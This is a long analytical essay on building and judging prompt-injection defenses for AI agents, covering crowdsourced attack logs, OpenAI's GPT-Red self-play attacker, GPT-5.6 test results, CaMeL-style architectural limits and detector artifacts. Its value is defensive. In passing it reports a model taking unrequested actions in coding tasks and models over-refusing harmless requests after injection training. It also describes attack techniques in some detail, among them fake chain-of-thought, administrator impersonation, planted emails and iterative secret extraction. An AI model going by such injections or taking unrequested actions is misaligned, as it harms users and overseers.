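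Suppose two agents face the same 100 attacks and each falls for 10, with no overlap. A benchmark built from the first agent's failures gives that agent an attack success rate of 100% and the second agent 0%. A benchmark built from the second agent's failures reverses the result. The agents are equally vulnerable, and the difference in their scores depends mostly on whose failures were used to build the benchmark. A developer could deliberately improve a model's ranking by training it on different data from the original target, so that it falls for different attacks.

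Bowman and Dahl add that this kind of selection can remove whole skills from a test if the target model already has them. A later model could lose one of those skills without affecting its score.

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measured how much the choice of target matters. The team mainly used an automatic filter in place of human attackers. The filter takes a model's internal representation of each test example, trains many simple classifiers on random portions of the data, and removes the examples that most of the classifiers get right. It then repeats this on the remaining examples. The team ran the filter with 18 models on four existing datasets, and tested all 18 models on every filtered version.

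Filtering made the tests harder for nearly every model. On one inference dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. But the models' ranking changed with the filter. Apart from the weakest, which could not fall further, models typically dropped several places when the filter used the same pretrained model they were built on, and none rose. The remaining examples were also the ones on which human annotators agreed least, so the rankings came to depend on the most disputable labels.

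Phang and colleagues point out that some of this instability is expected, because a few lucky answers can reorder the models when they all score close to chance. Their evidence on human-written tests is also more limited. On the last two rounds of Nie and colleagues' data, RoBERTa, the model that writers had tried to fool, scored well below chance, while most other models scored near chance. That fits the complaint, but only two of the models in the study had served as targets for human writers, and Phang and colleagues drew no firm conclusion from them.

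A more recent experiment suggests that stronger models don't solve the problem. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) showed models the four answer options, without the question, for 11,990 multiple-choice questions from Ukraine's examination for judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the right option 38.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Ovcharov removed the questions it could reliably answer this way, and Haiku's score on the remaining 8,128 fell to 20.4%. GPT-5.6, which had played no part in the filtering, still got 51.5% of them right. Most of the 18 other models tested stayed near chance once Ovcharov corrected for their tendency to favor certain answer positions, so the filter had some value, but it failed against the most capable models. The experiment used exam questions and involved no attackers, but it shows how a dataset cleaned with one model can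 keep flaws that only a better model can exploit.

For agents, the complaint applies much more to replayed logs than to live contests. Bowman and Dahl accept adversarial competitions as a supplement to ordinary tests when they compare how hard it is to find valid failures in each of several systems. The Arena was roughly that kind of competition while people were playing. The benchmark its organizers built afterwards is more open to the complaint, because it contains far more attacks that beat Gemini 2.5 Pro than attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5. Anyone who used it to compare those two models would be testing Gemini largely on its own known failures.

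### Two replies

In the randomized experiment by Kaushik and colleagues, adversarial data hurt performance on outside test sets. Defenders of crowdsourced attacks can answer that the experiment stopped too early. Its workers faced the same two models throughout, with no retraining, whereas adversarial data outperformed non-adversarial data in the 20-round study by Wallace and colleagues. But on outside test sets, those 20 rounds neither helped nor hurt. The longer study therefore weakens the claim that adversarial data does harm, but not the claim that its benefits are local.

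The other reply is specific to security. A researcher who wants a model to understand language cares about all the questions people might ask, and trick questions are a distorted sample of those. A company defending an agent needs it to withstand inputs chosen to make it fail, because real attackers, like the crowd, look for whatever works. On this view, the gains of 6 to 10 points on older adversarial sets are the result that matters. They are also evidence of a useful kind of generalization, since other people wrote those questions, at another time and partly against other models.

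This is a good reply, and it is right about what a security team should measure first.

It still means giving up the idea that attack logs make a model better in general, and measuring any harm to ordinary work separately. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) describes such harm in models that refused harmless requests or got them wrong after training on a narrow range of injections. But He and colleagues' small agent completed slightly more clean tasks after its training than before, so the harm isn't inevitable.

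The reply also assumes that the crowd resembles the attackers an agent will actually face. Players in a contest write for a particular scoring rule, often within a few weeks, and lose nothing when an attempt fails. A criminal may want money and not care whether the agent conceals what it did, and may have software that tries thousands of variations. If criminals use techniques that players had no reason to try, good results against the crowd are weak evidence that an agent can resist those techniques. In a small example from *PromptSleuth* (2025), which promotes a rival method, a detector trained on a known set of injections reached an F1 score of 98 on familiar attacks but did much worse on new styles.

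The security reply also doesn't justify a benchmark made from one model's failures. A company choosing between two agents needs to know which is harder to attack, and finding out requires attacks aimed at both.

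## The case for training on machine-made attacks and testing on human ones

A developer who worries that attack logs mostly reflect the game they came from could use them only for testing. The training attacks would come from a second language model, trained to attack the model being defended. OpenAI's GPT-Red, described in July 2026, is the largest published example of such an attacker.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing collections of attacks are too small to train on, whether they come from people, prompted language models or real incidents. A model trained on them quickly overfits, learning the patterns in the collection but not how to resist attacks in general. Each new ability an agent gains makes the shortage worse, because it gives attackers another way to attack.

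Even a log of more than a million attempts can be too small, mainly because it covers too few situations. The Agent Red Teaming challenge spread its 1.8 million attempts over only 44 scenarios, and the Arena had 41. More texts alone may not help, as He and colleagues' test suggested, so an automated attacker has to produce attacks that are varied as well as numerous.

If a model trains only on machine-made attacks and then resists human ones, it can't have done so by learning the peculiarities of the game the human attackers played. A model trained on part of that game's log and tested on the rest could have learned them. This advantage depends on keeping the human attacks out of training.

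Eric Wallace co-led the work on GPT-Red and also led the 20-round study in which people wrote statements about ten passages. Like that study, GPT-Red retrains the target repeatedly, but it replaces the workers with a model, which removes the long wait between rounds.

### How GPT-Red learns to attack

GPT-Red learned through self-play, in which an attacking model and the models it attacks train against each other. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent for a PDF agenda for a children's flag-football camp, and the agent searches the web for material. A training step on a task like this would go as follows:

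1. The system picks the task and a model to carry it out, called the defender.
2. It pauses the defender at a tool call and chooses one place where an outsider could plant text, such as a search result. It also gives the attacker a goal, such as making the agenda direct registration fees to a particular bank account.
3. The attacker drafts an injection, tries it on the defender, sees what happens and revises it.
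4. The attacker submits a final version. If it passes automatic checks, the system inserts it into the search result and the defender continues from there.
5. The system scores both models and updates them through reinforcement learning, which makes behavior that earned a reward more likely.

Most of the tasks come from the pool that OpenAI already uses to teach its agents to browse, handle email, call functions and write code. The team reuses them to address the shortage of situations. Whenever OpenAI adds tasks to teach a new skill, it can turn those into attack scenarios too.

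The attacker can change a single tool response or a few ordinary files, but not privileged files such as the user's standing instructions to the agent. This keeps the attacks realistic, because the attacker cannot win by editing parts of the run that no real outsider controls. An attack that breaks these rules gets no credit.

GPT-Red can learn more from a failed attempt than a contest player can. Besides the defender's response, it often receives the probabilities the defender assigned to its words, and sometimes a full record of the defender's steps. It can also write programs that test many variations at once. Wallace and colleagues tested whether revising attacks helps, using an attacker with no special training. With the same number of queries, the attacker succeeded more often when it revised one attack in response to the defender than when it made independent attempts.

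The attacker earns its reward when a valid attack achieves the assigned goal. The defender must ignore the injection and finish the user's task, which should discourage it from blocking attacks by abandoning the task.

### Why a single defender led to repetitive attacks

In the team's early experiments, the attacker trained against only one defender and often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Once one attack works reliably, training does little to push the attacker toward others. Automated attackers had this problem before GPT-Red, and OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes them repeating known strategies or producing new ones that fail.

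The team addressed this by training the attacker against many defenders, including models that resist different kinds of attack. No single trick beats all of them, so the attacker does better by probing each defender for its particular weakness. To check this, the team trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders, then replayed the attacks it had found for each one on the other eight. The replayed attacks often failed, which suggests that the attacker had learned to tailor them to each defender.

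Updating the defenders also matters. When the team trained only the attacker, it became good at beating the defender it practiced on, but it did worse against others and was more likely to repeat itself. Workers in the 20-round study also wrote more similar statements when their target stayed fixed. When both models learned, the attacker's success rate rose as it found a new approach and dipped as the defender learned to resist it. The attacker used simple commands to ignore earlier instructions early in training, and later used a more elaborate class of attack called fake chain-of-thought, in which the planted text imitates the agent's own reasoning.

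A controlled experiment provides the best evidence that self-play improves the defender. The team trained copies of a smaller model to resist direct injections, where the attacker writes in the chat window and tries to override the developer's rules. One copy faced attacks from a language model that had only been prompted to attack, another faced the same kind of attacker that could also query the defender, and a third faced an attacker that learned through self-play. The third copy improved fastest and became the most robust on tests not used in training.

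However, none of the copies trained on human attacks. The experiment shows that a learning attacker is better than a fixed one, but only argument so far supports the claim that human logs are too small. Testing that claim would require training one copy of a model on a contest log and another on GPT-Red's attacks, then letting new human players attack both.

### People and machines on the same scenarios

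The final GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained against OpenAI's earlier models, up to and including GPT-5.5. Its training used roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI then ran it in a replica of the Arena, with scenarios and goals that were not in its training. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for people.

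The 13% figure seems to understate what people achieved. The Arena's benchmark includes 109 attacks that beat GPT-5.1, with no more than nine from any scenario, so people must have beaten it in at least 13 of the 41 scenarios, or 32%. The paper describes a comparison of average attack success rates, so OpenAI may have measured how often human-written attacks worked in its replica instead of counting the scenarios that anyone broke. GPT-Red would still be well ahead at 84% against 32%, but by much less than the announcement implies.

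The human players also worked under different conditions from GPT-Red. GPT-5.1 joined the contest only in the last wave, and Dziemian and colleagues report that it received fewer attempts than the other models. Players didn't know which model they were attacking and could switch whenever they liked. GPT-Red had one assigned target and more information about how it responded.

Some of the machine's advantage comes from querying the defender. GPT-5.5, with no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the human success rate when it wrote a single attack without access to the defender. It did much better once it could test and revise its attacks, and GPT-Red did better still. On ten separate data-theft tasks, GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-Red on the easy ones but stopped making progress on the harder ones, so GPT-Red's special training seems to matter most when attacks are difficult.

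Outside researchers have built a strong attacker without anything like OpenAI's training run. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes PIMiner, which leaves the attacking model unchanged but keeps written notes on strategies that worked. It uses those notes to revise each attack over about ten queries. On 21 Arena scenarios it had not practiced on, its attack success rate against GPT-5.1 was 61.9%, or 13 scenarios. This suggests that machines can compete with a crowd on a fixed list of tasks, even on a modest budget.

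Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red isn't better than people in every respect, because people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it misses. The comparison couldn't measure that ability, since the organizers had already chosen the scenarios, where the injection would go and the harmful action.

Evidence is mixed on whether people or machines find new attack techniques. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) reports that an earlier trained attacker, aimed at the company's browser agent, found strategies that appeared in neither its human testing campaign nor outside reports. In one demonstration, a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

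OpenAI also presents fake chain-of-thought as a new class of attack that an early GPT-Red discovered, but the Arena's players used it too. It was the most successful strategy Dziemian and colleagues identified in the human log, working in 4.3% of about 13,900 attempts. When GPT-Red attacked a real agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, it got the price of an expensive item cut to 50 cents by impersonating a trusted administrator. Impersonation was also common in the Arena. This overlap makes GPT-Red a less impressive source of new ideas, but it strengthens the case for training on its attacks, because a model that learns to resist them is also practicing against attacks people use.

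### What GPT-5.6's results show

OpenAI used GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. It then tested the models in several ways that support different claims about generalization.

Some tests used GPT-Red's own attacks. The team sorted a set of them by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. The team also held out one set of tasks from each domain, such as web search, and excluded agentic coding from the injection training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of attacks in these held-out tests, and up to 89%.

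The coding result is the most interesting because it suggests that resistance learned while browsing or reading email can carry over to a different task. It isn't evidence of resistance to other attackers, since GPT-Red wrote the attacks for both training and testing. The defense also let almost half of the attacks through, which is far from secure, although the team deliberately chose strong attacks and some apparent failures may be grading errors.

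Another test replayed the human attacks from the Arena, and GPT-5.6 resisted 100% of them. The grader had initially marked one attack as successful, but the team inspected it and found that the grader was wrong. Supporters of training on machine-made attacks call for this kind of test and would predict this result.

It was also a fairly easy test for a strong model. The attacks were fixed texts from 2025, many of them written to beat weaker models. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed the 2,679 benchmark attacks, Claude Opus 4.5 already resisted 97.5% of them, which left GPT-5.6 little room to show an improvement. Most models in the contest, including GPT-5.1, also ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, while OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 with a high level of reasoning. The reasoning may have helped, since the same attacks succeeded 35% of the time against a version of Kimi K2 without reasoning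 and 30% against the version with it.

The human attacks were also not completely independent of OpenAI. The company helped design the Arena's scenarios and received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones. Wallace and colleagues list the human attacks as held out, which rules out the simplest problem, that GPT-5.6 had memorized them. But developers who test successive models on the same scenarios can still favor changes that happen to work there.

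OpenAI also had GPT-Red write new attacks for the Arena's scenarios and revise them in response to GPT-5.6. This test addresses the replay's main weakness because its attacks were new and adaptive. Fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded, and the rate had fallen with each model since GPT-5.3. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), an August update put the average success rate of indirect attacks at 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna.

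GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from GPT-Red, so GPT-Red's low success rate against it could mean either that the model has become hard to attack or that it has learned GPT-Red's habits. Skeptics raise the same objection to crowdsourced attacks.

The rate is also a share of attempts, so it can't be compared with the 84% of scenarios in which GPT-Red beat GPT-5.1. If each attempt had an independent 3.77% chance of success, an attacker with 50 tries would succeed at least once with probability

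1 − (1 − 0.0377)^50 ≈ 85%.

Real attempts aren't independent, and successes probably cluster in a few weak scenarios, so the true figure for a typical scenario could be much lower. A deployed product would have safeguards that OpenAI left out of this exercise.

### How much of the improvement came from GPT-Red

GPT-5.6 differs from earlier models in many ways besides its training on GPT-Red's attacks. OpenAI has not published results for an otherwise identical GPT-5.6 without that training, so the comparison across models can't isolate its effect. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) gives scores on two collections of known injections, where 1 is perfect:

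| Where the attacks were planted | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected services such as email | 0.649 | 0.971 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Search results and function outputs | 0.423 | 0.568 | 0.697 | not given | 0.910 |

Almost all of the improvement on connected services came between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, well before the final version of GPT-Red existed. Earlier versions may have contributed, but OpenAI's paper dates their use in training from GPT-5.2, while its announcement dates it from GPT-5.3. If the announcement is right, something else produced the largest jump in the table. The improvement on search results and function outputs was more gradual and continued through GPT-5.6, which fits better with a growing contribution from trained attackers.

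The results on fake chain-of-thought attacks give a stronger reason to credit GPT-Red. Resistance to direct attacks of this kind rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. General progress seems unlikely to explain such a large change on its own, and self-play also helped in the controlled experiment on the smaller model. The training evidently taught GPT-5.6 to resist techniques GPT-Red had found, but it is much less clear how well the model resists others.

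OpenAI reports that the training left ordinary abilities intact and did not make the model refuse legitimate requests. However, the system card records that in separate tests GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take unrequested actions in coding tasks. Nothing links this to the injection training, but it shows that the two models differ in other ways.

### Where human attacks still enter

In practice, the roles of people and machines overlap. Dziemian and colleagues note that developers also use trained attackers for testing, citing Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.5 with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. OpenAI says it can feed outside attackers' tactics into its automated training loop, and it still employs human testers. GPT-Red also benefits from examples and general guidance about which strategy to try.

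A contest log could also be a source of ideas for training attacks. A developer could take one new technique that a player discovered and have an attacking model apply it to thousands of different tasks, covering the range of situations that contests lack. The developer would then have to keep later contests out of this process, because a log that has guided the training attacks can no longer serve as an independent test.

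Few companies could afford the full approach. Wang and colleagues point out that attackers trained through reinforcement learning often transfer poorly to new targets, and that GPT-Red's solution to this problem requires about as much computing power as a full reinforcement learning run for a frontier model. OpenAI also keeps GPT-Red to itself because it doesn't want to give attackers the same abilities. A smaller developer might do better with a public log or a cheaper tool such as PIMiner, even if GPT-Red's attacks make better training data.

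Outsiders can test the central claim without access to GPT-Red by inviting people to attack a model trained on its attacks and letting them revise their attempts. If people succeeded mainly with techniques GPT-Red already uses, more self-play might be enough to fix the problem, but success with techniques it has never used would give developers a reason to put human discoveries back into training.

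## The case for limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Contest logs and automated attackers such as GPT-Red help developers train models to ignore planted instructions. Some security researchers think developers should assume that attackers will sometimes fool the agent despite this training, and should build the software around it so that a fooled agent can do little damage.

Suppose the invoice company from the earlier example lets its agent pay only the bank accounts in a supplier database, which the agent can't edit. If an email requests payment to a new account, ordinary code blocks the payment, however persuasive the email is. New wording and new techniques don't help the attacker, since they don't change which accounts are in the database. But the rule doesn't protect the company's calendar agent, which needs its own rules.

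### Why training might never be enough

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a field meant for data. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by fixing the command before they add the data, so the database never runs the data as a command. The article argues that language models don't separate commands from data, because a model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. It also warns against filters that block known attack phrases, since attackers can rephrase an attack in endless ways. For the same reason, even a very large log of attacks is incomplete.

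*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this argument by proving that when a model represents instructions and data in the same way, no mechanism inside the model can separate them perfectly. The theorem doesn't establish how often a well-trained model must fail, so it is compatible with GPT-5.6 resisting more than 96% of GPT-Red's attempts.

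Even a low failure rate matters if attackers can keep trying. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of Claude Opus 4.5 in which an automated attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. A rule restricting an agent's payments produces the same result for the same request every time, so an attacker can't get past it by repeating a request and has to find a gap in the rule.

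### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can be made reliably safe with current models, so they restrict the tasks an agent can perform in each design.

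In the most restrictive design, the model only picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. A customer service agent could send someone a link to their last order this way, but it couldn't summarize an email.

A looser design makes the agent commit to a plan before it reads anything untrusted. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then email the boss. An attacker who plants text in a calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, but can still change the email's contents.

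CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, develops this idea furthest. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request, but no untrusted text, and writes a short program for the task.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, such as an email address, a second model extracts it. The second model has no tools and can't send instructions back to the planner.
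4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, rules written in code check those labels and allow or refuse the call.

The labels matter because a fixed plan can still run on false data. Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in a group chat and send him the time of a meeting. An attacker could post a message giving their own address as Bob's, and the second model might return that address. The program would then follow the plan exactly and email the attacker. CaMeL's interpreter labels the address as coming from an untrusted message, so a rule can stop the email.

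Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 agent tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the attacks CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded, but it used almost three times as much text.

### Checking what the model produces

A developer can also check the agent's output with ordinary code, without changing the agent's design. The most striking result in favor of this approach comes from *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* by Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Swept AI, a company that sells security testing for AI systems.

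One team gave a chatbot based on Gemini 2.5 Pro three secrets in its standing instructions, including an access token. A second copy of Gemini then tried to extract them through the chat window, writing ten attacks per round and building on those that worked best. Each response got a score from 0 to 1, with 0.3 for each secret it contained word for word and smaller amounts for the chatbot's name or fragments of its instructions. The team tried nine setups and more than 20,000 attacks, stopping most runs at a score of 0.9 or after 500 rounds.

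| Setup | How it works | Round at which the score reached 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | | By round 9 |
| Input screening | Fixed patterns and a second model block suspicious messages | 39 |
| Security directives | Instructions forbid revealing credentials | 49 |
| Delimiters | Tags mark the user's message as data | 84 |
| Instruction hierarchy | The developer's instructions claim top priority | 247 |
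| Sandwich | Security rules open and close the instructions | 277 |
| Output filter | Code blocks any response that repeats part of the instructions | Never |
| All defenses combined | | Never |
| All except the output filter | | Never (highest score 0.1) |

Deep and colleagues conclude that every defense that relied on the model eventually broke, while output filtering leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. They did three runs with the filter alone and three with the full combination, each with 5,000 attacks. That makes 30,000 attacks, so the 15,000 figure apparently counts only one of the two setups.

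The last row of the table complicates the first half of their conclusion. Without the output filter, the combined defenses leaked something in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but a score of 0.1 is too low for a leak to include a whole secret. Layers of imperfect defenses therefore protected the secrets for 500 rounds, at least from being repeated word for word. None of the nine setups retrained the model on attacks, so the experiment is weak evidence about adversarial training.

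The filter's perfect record is also weaker evidence of protection than it seems. The filter and the scoring system both looked for exact strings, so the filter blocked nearly everything that could have counted as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that a response paraphrasing the instructions or encoding a secret could have passed the filter without being counted as a leak.

A fixed secret is unusually easy to guard because the defender knows the exact string and no honest user needs to see it. An agent's harmful actions can rarely be identified this way. For example, buying three packs of coffee is correct if the user asked for three but harmful if they asked for one, so a list of forbidden outputs can't separate the two cases. Deep and colleagues' simpler advice to keep secrets out of the model's instructions is more useful for agents, because a model can't leak a secret it never receives.

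Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends this advice to an agent's other permissions. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted content, accessing private data, and changing things or communicating with outsiders. For example, an email assistant that reads messages from strangers and searches a private inbox should send new mail only to trusted recipients or after a person approves the draft. If a task needs all three, Meta recommends human supervision, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired reviewers may approve unsafe actions.

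### Tasks that don't fit the limits

CaMeL probably reduces an agent's usefulness more than its small loss on AgentDojo suggests. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing new information. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this and also contain helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page asking the user to log in. CaMeL completed far fewer of these tasks because it doesn't let the agent revise its plan in response to what it finds.

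Some requests require an agent to act on untrusted text. A user might ask an agent to read an email and add any meeting it proposes to the calendar. Other requests don't name an action, such as asking an agent to do whatever an email says. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found that attacks succeeded much more often on these open-ended requests than on requests where the user named the action, even if the details came from the content. The requests that most need protection are therefore the hardest to limit, because the user hasn't said which actions to allow.

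The loss in completed tasks can be large even compared with other defenses. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a set of newly written attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time against an undefended agent and 2.5% of the time against CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 27.5% of tasks. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injections, let through 7.5% of attacks and completed 90% of tasks. The figures are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests only about 40 cases, so the difference in security between the two defenses could easily be chance, though the difference in completed tasks is too large for that.

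*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) is more optimistic and predicts that the performance loss will shrink as models get better at planning. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested the limits of planning by adapting CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner never sees the screen, so it has to prepare for whatever might appear there. Its plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four on AgentDojo. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without this protection, the protected agent completed 57% when given five attempts at each, but only 28% on the first attempt. That is a large loss, though many people would have expected an agent that plans without seeing the screen to fail almost completely.

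### Rules and the harm they permit

Someone also has to write the rules and update them whenever the agent gets a new tool. Progent, a system that checks each tool call against a list of permitted tools and arguments, reduces this work by having a language model write the list. But this again gives attackers a model they can try to fool, because Progent can widen its permissions in response to what the agent reads. Li and colleagues also found that agents using Progent completed far fewer tasks when they had many tools, because accurate rules became harder to write.

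In a small test by Narisetty and colleagues, Progent cut the average attack success rate against a weak open model from 25.8% to 4.2%. They also designed an attack to trick the model that writes the rules, and it succeeded 2.6% of the time. They used a single handwritten template, so the attack may have been a poor one. With Progent, the share of tasks the agent completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%.

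*INFUSE* (2026) reports worse results for agents that run commands in a shell. A simplified check based on CaMeL barely changed the attack success rate, and Progent cut completed tasks by 64% to 75% on three of the four models with available figures. Of the three defenses compared, only the one that worked inside the model measurably improved security. The experiment used adapted versions of CaMeL and Progent, so it doesn't show that the full CaMeL would fail. The poor results may be because a shell is a single tool that can do almost anything, which makes it hard to allow useful commands without also allowing harmful ones.

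The most basic problem is that an agent can do harm through actions the rules permit. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent may send email, an attacker can try to leak data in a message that looks routine. The Arena's scenarios concentrate on such cases because Dziemian and colleagues chose harmful actions close to the user's task. In one, an agent checking for urgent messages marks an email about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary. A rule that blocked agents from marking email as read would stop this attack, but it would also stop much of what people want from an email assistant.

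Foerster and colleagues found a similar gap in their own system. They disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. The click followed the agent's plan, which included a step for dealing with cookie notices. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) addresses this with lists of approved operations for each website, but it leaves open whether websites will provide these lists and how to catch harm hidden inside a valid request.

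### What attack logs can add

The tool calls in an attack log are more useful for designing limits than the wording of the attacks. In LLMail-Inject, every successful email had to trigger a particular tool call, so one rule about that call could have blocked them all, regardless of their wording. A developer can use an attack log to see which permissions attackers used and whether the agent needed them.

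However, contest logs are a poor guide to which permissions criminals would want to use, because the organizers usually choose the harmful action. Records from deployed agents could provide some of this information. David C recommends monitoring failed tool calls in particular, since attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works and their early failures can reveal them.

Developers can also use logs to test limits, by taking the harmful tool calls from successful attacks and sending them directly to the rules, as if the model had obeyed every injection. This reveals gaps that would go unnoticed if a strong model resisted the attack. The test can't reveal harmful actions that no player attempted. The Arena's log also doesn't record how players would respond to separate filters, because the organizers asked vendors to switch them off.

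A contest with the limits in place would fill that gap. Players would soon stop trying actions that the rules block and look for harmful ones that the rules allow. Only the model's own judgment can stop those actions, so the attacks that cause them may be the most valuable to train on.

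## Whether detectors learn the attack or the marks of the game it came from

A defense trained on attacks logged from a game could learn what that game's messages look like instead of what makes a message an attack. The risk is greatest for detectors, because they only have to label a text as an attack or as harmless.

### Guessing the answer from one sentence

The best-known case of this problem comes from natural language inference. To build SNLI, a large dataset from 2015, researchers showed crowdworkers a photo caption and asked them to write three sentences: one definitely true given the caption, one possibly true, and one definitely false. A model given one of these sentences without the caption should do no better than chance at telling which of the three kinds it is.

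In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the workers' sentences alone. It chose the right label 67% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label.

The clues came from habits that helped workers write quickly. Many workers made a sentence false by using a word such as "nobody" or "never". They often made one true by replacing a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal", or by deleting words, which made true sentences shorter. The word "cat" was a sign of a false sentence, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. The instructions may have caused some of these habits, since their example of a true sentence used the words "animals" and "outdoors", and both became signs of a true sentence.

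Models that saw both sentences also did much better on examples where the clues led the one-sentence classifier to the right answer. The best of the three that Gururangan and colleagues tested scored 93.4% on those examples and 72.7% on the rest.

These clues are dataset artifacts, the same kind of regularity that the 20-round study measured with its statement-only model. Artifacts are hard to delete because they come from the mix of examples, not from errors in individual ones. If researchers removed every false sentence containing "no", the word would remain mostly in the other two groups and become a new clue. Artifacts inflate scores most when the test data resemble the training data, which is why *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) tested models on datasets they had not trained on.

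### How a game marks its log

Attack logs have a cruder version of this problem. A detector's harmless examples come from outside the log, so any difference between the two sources also separates attacks from harmless text, even if it has nothing to do with attacking.

Every entry in LLMail-Inject is an email with a subject line and a body. To score at three of the four levels, players had to make the assistant send one fixed word to one fixed address. A detector could catch many of these emails by looking for the address, but a real attacker would use a different one. Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge the narrow goal as a limitation. They chose it so that they could compare 64 combinations of setting, defense and model and still collect enough attacks on each.

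Mosscap, another log from Lakera, the company behind Gandalf, contains 224,000 attempts to extract a password. In the version detector researchers have used, every attempt comes after the same standing instructions and secret. A detector that is given the whole conversation could learn to flag those instructions and make little use of what the player wrote.

### Holding out whole datasets

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much standard tests overstate detectors' performance on data from a new source. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, combined 18 datasets, which together hold about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The datasets include Mosscap, LLMail-Inject, a small Gandalf set, collections of jailbreaks and harmful requests, and harmless text such as emails from the energy company Enron.

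The main detectors were linear probes, which read a language model's internal activity without changing the model. When Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, processes a prompt, its last layer produces a list of 4,096 numbers, called activations, at the end of the user's message. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. A high total means the prompt is probably an attack.

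Fomin first tested the probes with standard five-fold cross-validation, which mixes all the data, splits it into five parts, and tests on each part after training on the other four. Every dataset therefore contributes to both training and testing. Fomin then held out one dataset at a time, training on the rest and testing on the one held out. The Gandalf set had only 114 prompts, so Fomin merged it into Mosscap, which left 17 datasets to hold out.

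The main measure was AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The probe's AUC was 0.996 with cross-validation but 0.912 with whole datasets held out, so the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. For probes on three other language models, AUC fell by about 0.08 to 0.17.

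Six of the datasets come with an official test split, which allows a comparison for each one:

| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy on its own test split | Accuracy when held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | Attacks from a password game | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Enron | Ordinary emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | Attacks and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Qualifire | Attacks and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
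| Jayavibhav | Attacks and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Deepset | Attacks and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |

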